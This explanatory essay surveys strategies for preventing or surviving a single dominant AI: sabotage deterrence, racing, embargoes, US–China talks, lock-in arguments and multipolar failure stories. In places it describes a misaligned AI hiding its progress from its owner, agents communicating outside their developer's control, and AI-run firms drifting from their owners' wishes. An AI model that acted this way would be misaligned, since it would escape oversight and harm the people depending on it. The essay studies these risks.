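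False alarms could be common even if intelligence services were quite accurate. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would correctly identify 45 projects and wrongly accuse 95, so if its government attacked all of them, about two-thirds of the attacks would be mistakes. Something similar happened in 1943, when Norwegian commandos destroyed heavy-water equipment at Vemork because the Allies feared that Germany would use it to build an atomic bomb, though the German project was nowhere near producing one.

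Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining spying with transparency into data centres. This would help, but a leader that wants to dominate has little reason to open its data centres, particularly if rivals might use what they learn to plan an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe watching rival projects as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear-cut solution.

States could find it hard to decide where the red lines should be, because a bid for AI dominance, unlike a nuclear explosion, could consist of many small steps. A company might let AI do 20% of its research this year, 30% next year and 40% the year after, with no single step that seemed worth a war. States could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of chips in a training run, but a better algorithm would let the leader make the same progress with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree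 on thresholds and announce their responses beforehand. If they can't agree, some vagueness might still deter a cautious leader, which wouldn't know how far it could safely go, but a bolder one would probably keep testing the limit.

A leader could also spread its project over many sites or hide part of it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret with other methods, and inspectors discovered how much it had built only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI projects are in some ways easier to restart than nuclear ones, because developers save copies of a model while they train it. But AI projects still need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide and slow to replace.

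Hendrycks and colleagues reply that sabotage remains relatively easy, since it can range from hacking to bombing. But sabotage that only delays a project may have to be repeated. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back by four, it is still two months ahead and now expects another attack.

The threat itself could lead to war. An attacked country might not believe that its rival only wanted to stop a computer program, and it might retaliate against the rival's data centres or armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that remote data centres and clearly announced responses should reduce this risk. They also think some leaders would prefer the risk to constant doubt about their country's survival.

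*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is more pessimistic. It predicts that, without international coordination, superpowers will race until one of them dominates, they lose control of AI, or one that is behind starts a major war. War becomes likely if AI progress is highly predictable or visible, because the superpowers that are behind can then see that they will lose everything unless they attack soon.

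Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency to prevent a war, while *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that visibility will cause one. Both could be right in different circumstances. If the leader believes the follower's threat to attack and is able to stop, a follower that sees the lead growing can demand a halt and get one without fighting. If the leader doubts the threat, or fears that another rival will overtake it during the halt, the follower can use the same information to decide when to attack.

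MAIM has the advantage of requiring little trust, since any country capable of sabotage can act alone. Its main weakness is that followers may not see the danger in time. It also relies on the people in charge of the leading project to give way. If a misaligned AI were hiding its progress from its owner, a threat against the owner's country wouldn't stop the AI, because the owner wouldn't know there was anything to stop.

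### Winning first and setting terms afterwards

The opposite strategy is to help one side get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, and thought that a lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991. He wanted the United States to stop China from stealing its companies' research, and expected the government to take charge of developing superintelligence. Once America and its allies were clearly winning, they could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it agreed not to build its own superintelligence.

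Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty would be unstable because a country that secretly resumed AI development might gain a decisive lead within months. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little, because the other side could still destroy it. He also argued that a large lead would make AI safer. A leader that spent six months checking whether its AI was aligned would keep first place if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead.

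His point about safety is good as long as the leader spends its lead on checking. It could instead use the time to get further ahead, or let AIs it doesn't fully trust take over the research to finish sooner.

The strategy also depends on China not seeing the lead, or not being able to act on it, before the offer comes. The commitment problem arises here too, because China couldn't hold the winner to its promise. A treaty might be harder to reach later than now, because each side would have spent years making chips the other couldn't count.

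### What could middle powers do?

Most countries have no realistic chance of leading the race and would be followers even if the United States and China kept each other in check.

According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, these middle powers have very little leverage. They are unlikely to build a superintelligence first, and none of them alone can make a superpower stop trying. They could lose some of their influence if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies, because those companies' governments could then threaten to withdraw the AI. The democracies among them would also risk having AI manipulate their voters.

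A middle power might instead bandwagon, joining one of the superpowers and hoping that it wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the country's patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If these had independent chances of 50%, 70% and 70%, the chance of all three would be about a quarter. Even if all three happened, the country would depend entirely on its patron's goodwill, since it could no longer change sides and could do nothing if the patron violated its sovereignty.

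Middle powers would have more leverage than this suggests if they acted together. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If their governments agreed to stop sales to a leader, the leader would need years to replace these suppliers.

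An embargo would work slowly, however. Suppose a leader has been doubling its stock of chips every year. If its suppliers cut it off today, it will have half as many chips in a year as it had planned, and a quarter as many in two years. But if the chips it already owns are enough to automate AI research, the embargo will come too late. Middle powers would therefore have to act on early signs, while their governments and companies are still earning a lot from selling to the leader.

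They would also have to trust each other, because if one supplier stopped selling, its competitors could charge more. Taiwan and South Korea have the most leverage over an American leader, but they also have the most to lose by using it, since they rely on the United States for their defence. So far the pressure has mostly come from the United States. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, largely because Washington asked it to. That shows how powerful an embargo can be, but also that a superpower may be better at organising one than a group of middle powers.

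### The agreement in AI 2040

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for how the United States and China could stop racing. *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but the organisation presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a plan for two countries to regulate the most advanced AI together. It calls the plan basically an arms control deal, which would let each country take the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

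According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, the deal would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research and require "total research transparency". If companies published what they were doing, both governments could see which research was dangerous and stop it. MAIM is unreliable because nobody outside a project knows how far it has got, and transparency would deal directly with that problem.

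The two countries would check each other by tracking chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, says they would account for 98.5% of the chips at audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, development would pause once models reached the level of human geniuses, so that researchers could work on alignment. Companies would then deploy millions of these AIs.

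The remaining 1.5% of chips would give a cheat about one sixty-sixth of the computing power at the audited sites, but better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips needed. If the requirement halved every year, a secret project with all the missing chips could do in about six years what the audited sites can do now. Publishing research would make this easier, because the cheat could use new algorithms without having to develop them. The deal would therefore have to control which algorithms were published or find more of the missing chips over time.

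According to the same summary, the plan allows one or two years to develop ways for each side to check the other without trusting it, and assumes it would be about ten years before anyone could assemble enough computing power in secret. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, work on verification would have to start by 2028. The two governments would also have to agree on terms in time, and the followers' ability to act depends more on that agreement than on the technology.

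Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the United States and China wouldn't agree to the AI 2040 plan. Both might fear losing control of AI, but they would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and how to divide the gains. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and enough time to catch up, which would make it attractive to Beijing and unacceptable to Washington. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment.

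This objection is serious because the terms Washington would dislike most are also the ones that would help the deal last, by preventing the large shift in power that makes promises hard to keep. Washington might still accept near equality if it feared losing control of its own AI, or if China was about to catch up anyway. It would be less likely to accept it while it thought it was winning.

### The US–China dialogue

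The talks the US and China have begun are much less ambitious. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent left out export controls on chips, the subject that most affects the two sides' relative power.

Later that week, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two sides, though only the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

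Neither statement defined an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American experts on what might count as one. Paul Triolo suggested an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country, and Kyle Chan suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries still needed a shared definition of a major risk, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information.

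The channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by mistake, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. This would work only if Washington knew the agents were American and Beijing believed the denial. In the Hugging Face case, a reporting rule wouldn't have helped until OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved.

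Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that the two countries would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military pledge, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

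Chinese and American officials had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Each side might learn something about the other's capabilities, but nothing in the announcements requires a company to reveal a model it is using in secret. A leader could get far ahead without causing an incident, so there would be nothing to report. If a follower found out, it could complain under the agreement but couldn't use it to make the leader stop.

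The race has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead, which is a milder form of Aschenbrenner's argument.

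The two countries have some experience of discussing these subjects. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that organises them. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Chan, who works at Brookings, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead and wants to stay there, while China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Both therefore still have something to gain from racing, and a treaty would require them to give that up before they know who would have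 won.

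## Once in place, would a singleton last?

A singleton must by definition be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, so a new one is secure at first, but it could lose that ability later. Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challenges from within.

A lasting singleton could produce lock-in, where some state of affairs, such as a ruler's goals, becomes nearly impossible to change. But a singleton could also last for ages while its goals slowly changed. Its goals could even outlive it if it broke up into parts that all still shared them.

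### What ends human regimes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the best-known argument that an AI could make a regime permanent. They examine why human governments have fallen or changed course, and ask whether the same causes would still operate once AGI exists.

| What ends or changes human regimes | Would an AI ruler escape it? |
|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Yes, if it keeps copies of itself |
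| Succession | Yes, until it builds a successor |
| Rebellion | Mostly, if loyal AIs do all the essential work |
| Drift of values | Uncertain |
| Outside rivals | Yes, unless there are independent space colonies or aliens |
| Natural disaster | Yes, probably for millions of years |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since death might seldom end a dictator's rule but matter a great deal when it does. If the AI serves a human owner, then for the singleton to last, the owner also has to live longer or leave instructions that the AI will keep following.

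Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. An AI ruler with robot soldiers wouldn't need human ones. It might not need to watch its subjects closely either. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approve of him.

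Outside rivals ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Such rivals can also weaken a regime without fighting, as when Soviet party members lost faith after seeing that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A singleton's subjects would have no foreign country to compare with their own.

Natural disasters are a small threat even to people. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. Machines should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking out the Sun, and machines could run on nuclear power. But in one to two billion years the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, and an AI would have to move elsewhere long before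 the Sun swallows the planet.

### How an AI could preserve its goals

Value drift is harder to rule out, and most of *AGI and Lock-in* deals with it. The first problem is storing the goals, because a written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about new questions. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind that understood their aims, either a copy of a human brain or an AI that had questioned them at length. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

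Digital storage can keep such a mind unchanged for as long as the hardware is maintained. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the system keeps the version found in most copies. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 3 in 10,000. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the copies have to be far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

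But a preserved mind that never learned anything would be a poor ruler, and learning might change its goals. Human values are mixed up with habits and intuitions that experience alters, and an AI's may be too. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the AIs doing the daily work should often be reset to an earlier, well-tested state. Where an AI needs long experience, AIs with less experience would supervise it, because their goals are less likely to have changed. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way and let them compare their conclusions.

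If some argument still led the copies astray, the institution could keep them from hearing it. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress to prevent anything its founders hadn't foreseen.

The last step is enforcement. AIs loyal to the stored goals would run the army, the power stations and everything else the institution needed, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. They would also have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

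They could do this by assigning an AI to watch each person, although Finnveden and colleagues think much less would probably be enough. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion a year, which a world made much richer by AI could easily afford.

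### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. They also assume that somebody has worked out how to give an AI lasting, reliable loyalty to a chosen goal. That is well beyond what developers can do today, because before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents from communicating with each other.

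The institution would need less from its AIs than a company racing its competitors does. AIs of roughly human ability would be enough, and with no rivals, the institution could spend years testing each one. The assumption is therefore easier to accept for a ruler already in power than for an AI company trying to become that ruler, because the company wouldn't have years for testing.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a singleton might still end because it meets aliens stronger than itself, runs out of usable energy or suffers some physical event that affects the whole universe. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it by letting everything stagnate. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they admit they can't identify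 and rule out every source of drift.

Voting protects well against random drift, but it doesn't help if all the copies make the same mistake. An argument that would convince one copy to abandon its goals would probably convince the others. Fresh copies are safer because they haven't heard the argument, but they can't judge a new situation without learning about it, and the argument may be part of what they need to learn.

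### Could a singleton split from within?

If a singleton consisted of many copies of a human mind, they might fall out immediately, because each would care about its own happiness. Copies of an AI could start with the same goals and still come to interpret them differently. Suppose their goal is to protect democracy, and a few centuries later somebody proposes giving the vote to newly designed minds. The copies that run the army might think this protects democracy, while those that run the factories think it destroys democracy. Each side would then believe that the other had drifted from the original goal, and that loyalty to the goal required resisting the other side.

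To avoid this, Finnveden and colleagues would centralise the interpretation of the goal. The other AIs would aim to do whatever the centre intended, and would ask when they were unsure. A mistake or a successful attack at the centre could then affect everything, so they suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before issuing instructions. These could still form factions, but there would be far fewer interpreters to watch. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage to a very centralised system.

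Delegating to an AI is riskier when it is cleverer than those checking it. A supervisor can spot treachery by an AI of its own ability because it would understand any plan that AI could make, but it might not understand the plans of a more capable successor. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either improving AIs in small steps, with several testers examining each one, or never improving them at all. A singleton could stop improving its AIs only if it also prevented everyone else from building better ones.

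Small errors can add up over many successors. If a singleton replaced itself once a century, and each successor had a 99.9% chance of keeping the original goals, the chance that the goals survived 100,000 years would be 37%. For a 90% chance that they survived a million years, each successor's chance of losing them could be no more than about 1 in 95,000. This calculation assumes that nobody notices a failure and corrects it. A singleton that kept its first version could compare every successor with that version instead of the latest one, so that small changes didn't accumulate.

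A misaligned AI would also have to give any successor the goals it wanted. It would have come to power because its developers failed at this, and it might be no better at it than they were. If it knew that, it might delay building a successor until it had solved the problem, and with no rivals left it could wait without being overtaken.

### Hanson's doubts and Millidge's reply

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep a ruler's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, yet its owners keep changing it and it gets harder to maintain.

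Hanson calls this second process "rot". In *Will World Government Rot?*, he explains that programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Every further change then takes more work, until replacing the whole program is easier. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, although a ruler can occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older companies grow more slowly, and Hanson cites a 2023 survival analysis of premodern states as evidence that those states also decayed with time. He asks whether a world government would decay too, especially since it would have no outside competition to keep it efficient.

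Internal decay threatens a ruler's competence more than its goals. A singleton could keep its original goals and still become steadily worse at achieving them. Today, other states would overtake a government in that condition, or its people would leave for better ones. Bostrom notes that these corrections wouldn't operate in a singleton. The absence of rivals might therefore make a singleton decay faster and also let it survive, unless somebody inside it became strong enough to take over.

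Hanson thinks a world government built like today's governments probably wouldn't last long, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries about one run by "futarchy". In this system, which he has proposed, people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Such a government, if told to preserve itself, might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. His doubts that a world government would last are therefore mostly about the competence of human institutions, and a capable AI could overcome that limitation just as futarchy might.

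Beren Millidge expects AIs to avoid much of the friction that makes large organisations inefficient. Officials in an empire pursue their own interests, so the empire has to spend effort watching them, which also slows down honest people. If the parts of an AI shared one goal, they could do without most of this monitoring and exchange ideas directly instead of writing reports. Millidge therefore thinks an AI could keep benefiting from growth well past the size at which a human organisation becomes unwieldy.

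This answers the point about the inefficiency of scale only if the parts keep the same goal. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that relies on supervisors, loyalty tests and repeated checks, which is the kind of policing Millidge hopes AIs can do without. All this might be too great a burden for an AI still competing with others, but an established singleton could bear it. The inefficiency is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI would win than to doubt that it would last.

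### Are singletons always stable?

According to *Paths to singleton*, multipolar worlds can become singletons, but singletons are always stable. If this is true, even a small recurring chance of a singleton forming makes one almost certain in the long run. For example, if a multipolar world has a 1% chance each century of becoming a singleton, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000 years.

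The result changes if singletons can break up. If they too have a 1% chance of ending each century, the world will spend about half its time as a singleton and half as a multipolar world. If their chance is 0.1%, the world will spend about 91% of its time as a singleton.

*Paths to singleton* claims that a singleton is "always stable" because it has both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. The incentive is easy to accept, since almost any goal is safer if nobody can interfere with it. The ability has to last forever, and for this the essay relies on its assumption that agents with the same goals act as one. A singleton made up of such agents can have no factions, and if its goals never change, nothing inside it can turn against it. Without the assumption, a singleton is a very powerful organisation that has to keep its members in line, and the claim becomes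 a prediction about how well it will do so.

The line between the two kinds of world is also less clear than the claim requires, because a coalition that coordinates well enough is itself a singleton. The essay's author conceded in a comment that the boundary was blurry. He gave the example of AIs that jointly build an overseer that could take control of any of them but is designed only to enforce their agreement. MacAskill describes a similar treaty between two countries, whose military and police AIs would all be built to obey it. Bostrom would probably call the overseer a singleton, though the AIs that built it might say they had preserved a balance of power.

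Multipolar worlds could also be permanent. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, each power could keep what it had indefinitely. Suppose a multipolar world has a 1% chance each century of becoming a permanent singleton and a 2% chance of settling into a permanent balance. It will then end up as a singleton only a third of the time.

### How short-term power could become permanent

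A new singleton wouldn't need all the technology for permanent rule at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls the point at which this process can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity".

How long a regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. A regime with a 10% chance of losing power every decade has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the first period is a decade and each later period is twice as long as the last, but the risk per period stays at 10%, the regime has a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million years, though it will still fall eventually. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger then comes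 in the first few decades, before the regime has the technology that would make it secure.

Many rulers have tried to entrench themselves for a while, so MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some would use AI to do so. Longer lives would give them a selfish reason to, because they would be alive to enjoy the results. Also, if AI packed a century of upheaval into a few years, even a ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office might have to make the regime far more stable than any before it.

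MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because an event can affect the distant future without making anything permanent. A world dictator might later give up power or change his mind, but the future would still depend heavily on who he was. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much better or worse it might turn out, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this drop to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

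That figure is a personal judgement, and others who take lock-in seriously have acknowledged how little supports it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since given a detailed argument that lock-in is possible. The likelihood of lock-in is much harder to estimate, because nobody has yet built the kind of institution the paper describes.

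### What space would change

Distance makes central control slow. The nearest other star is about four light-years away, so a colony there would wait more than eight years for a reply. On the far side of the galaxy, the wait would be over 100,000 years. A singleton that only wanted to survive the death of the Sun could settle a few neighbouring stars and stay in touch with them. If it wanted to spread much farther, it would have to send out colonies that could govern themselves.

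Finnveden and colleagues think such colonies could still preserve the founder's goals. Each would carry an exact copy of the goals, along with rules for settling any differences when colonies met. But if a founder sent out 1,000 colonies, each with a 99.9% chance of staying loyal, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them stayed loyal. One disloyal colony within reach would end the singleton, by Bostrom's definition. The other 999 might still follow the founder's goals, so the lock-in could outlast the singleton.

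A singleton would find it much harder to recover a lost colony if defence is easier than attack in space, as MacAskill and Millidge both suggest it might be. An attacker has to carry everything across light-years, while the defenders can use all the resources of their own star system. But the defenders might get little warning. A projectile launched from four light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about two weeks after the light from its launch. Nobody knows whether settled systems could protect themselves against such weapons.

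Whoever settled space first might be able to keep it. MacAskill points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI research speeds up. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival.

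A leader could therefore fix its share of the future by keeping others out of space, without conquering them. In a 2026 discussion published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States could do this. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity. They also discuss how rivals might fight back, such as by jamming.

A lead in rockets lasts only until others build their own, so the leader would have to use that lead to stop them. Millidge thinks a ban on rival launches might have to last for thousands or even millions of years, until the leader's colonies in distant galaxies were too well established to dislodge. Only something close to a singleton could enforce a ban for that long. Within the solar system, a much shorter monopoly might let the leader outgrow everyone else. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future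 Better*, MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting how much of space anyone can claim. Both would have to happen while several powers could still enforce them on each other.

Even a singleton that held all its colonies together might eventually meet an alien rival. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to encounter expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* also puts the first sighting of aliens billions of years away, so they are unlikely to disturb a singleton in its first few million years.

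## Is one dominant AI more dangerous than several rivals?

A singleton is worth preventing only if the alternative is better for people. Several rival AIs might keep each other in check, but they might also fight, or competition might lead them to disregard what happens to people. Bostrom lists what the world could gain or lose from a singleton.

### What a singleton could prevent or ruin

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which waste resources even if no war follows and could end in a war that kills everyone. A race to settle space could be just as wasteful. Anyone who paused to conserve resources would lose territory to those who didn't, so everyone might use up resources that could have lasted much longer. Hanson modelled this race in 1998 and predicted that it would happen unless there was a singleton.

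Competition could also determine what kinds of minds exist. If AIs that care only about copying themselves multiply fastest, they will eventually outnumber the rest. A singleton could change which traits help an AI spread, for example by limiting how many copies each AI may make.

Bostrom also thinks a singleton could prevent extreme inequality, though a dominant AI might cause it. A world authority that existed before anyone had a decisive lead could share out the benefits of superintelligence, while a leader that created the singleton itself could keep them.

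The main danger of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming monstrous. With ten independent governments of equal size, on average a tenth of humanity would suffer under a monstrous one, but the chance that all ten go bad is one in ten billion. With a singleton the average is the same, but the chance that everyone suffers is 10%.

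A singleton would also lack the outside pressure and examples that help correct bad governments today. A good singleton could partly make up for this by letting very different societies flourish under its protection, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

### The 10% thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeated all the others, people would have a 10% chance of being safe. If a large number of AIs survived, about 10% of them would be aligned, so people would almost certainly have some powerful allies. They think people would be better off with these allies than depending on whether a single dominant AI was aligned.

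The answer depends on how many AI allies people need. The table gives the chance that enough AIs are aligned, assuming that all the AIs are equally strong and that the alignment of each is independent of the others.

| Share of AIs that must be aligned to protect people | One winner | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
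| 30% | 10% | 7% | almost 0 |

Having many rival AIs is far safer than having one dominant AI if 5% of them are enough to protect people, but one dominant AI is safer if it takes 30%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise the possibility that every additional AI makes humanity safer, but in this calculation a very large number of AIs helps only if people need less than 10% of them on their side.

A minority of aligned AIs could be enough to protect people if the other AIs disagreed. If two hostile blocs each had 45% of the world's power, the aligned AIs with the remaining 10% could decide which bloc won, and could ask for people's safety in return. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare this to the influence that small states gain by joining coalitions. But if the other 90% made a deal among themselves, as Kokotajlo expects, they wouldn't need the aligned AIs or the people. The aligned AIs might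 also have less than 10% of the power, because making an AI safe may leave it slightly less capable (the "alignment tax").

The assumption of independence is doubtful too, since AIs built in similar ways may share the same flaw. If ten AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that people have an ally is 10%, the same as with one winner. If there is an 80% chance that the AIs' alignment is linked in this way and a 20% chance that it is independent, the chance of having at least one ally is 21%, compared with 65% under full independence.

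Shared flaws are also hard to notice. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, warns that when similar AI agents all make the same mistake, it can look as if they have checked each other's work and agreed. If nine similar AIs all judged a tenth to be safe, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

Even with enough allies, people might die in a war between AIs. Suppose there is a 65% chance that people have the allies they need, but also a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After 187 years, people's chance of having survived would be below the 10% chance they had with a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that frequent conflict could make a single dominant AI the safer gamble, but they tentatively prefer several AIs.

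Millidge also gives a reason why the 10% could rise over time. A single winner has to be aligned on the first attempt, but if no AI can dominate, people can learn from a misaligned one and do better with the next. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen a model like it. The methods that now work reasonably well came from trial and error on earlier models. This is a strong argument for rivalry as long as people and their allies can contain the failures.

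### Failure without a single culprit

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out with no single AI or person to blame. In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies begin to use software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that hesitate fall behind, so the rest automate too. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mostly with each other, until they can keep running without supplies from outside the group.

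People see little reason to object, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Countries that regulate the companies strictly lose business to those that don't, and then relax their rules. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

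Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. Shutting down one dangerous company wouldn't stop the process, because a competitor would take over its role. He therefore wants researchers to study how AIs and companies could agree to compete less fiercely, as well as how to align each AI.

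Readers objected that an aligned AI running a company wouldn't let its shareholders starve, so the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI was doing what the board wanted. If the meetings slowed the company down, the board might tell the AI to carry on without them, even if the AI warned that its decisions would then suit the board less well. Every board might wish the others would slow down too.

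The reply explains how companies could drift away from what their owners want, but why that drift would end in extinction is less clear. Owners running out of water would have an overwhelming reason to resume the meetings, and an AI that was still mostly aligned would help them. The story therefore works only if the AIs become seriously misaligned before people notice the danger.

In a faster version, three AI-run organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day, so one could become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. When one organisation begins to pull ahead, the three avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into separate sectors. The balance of power holds, but people still die because none of the three organisations needs them.

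### Natural selection among AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition would also change the AIs. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AIs could meet these conditions, since developers build many versions, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

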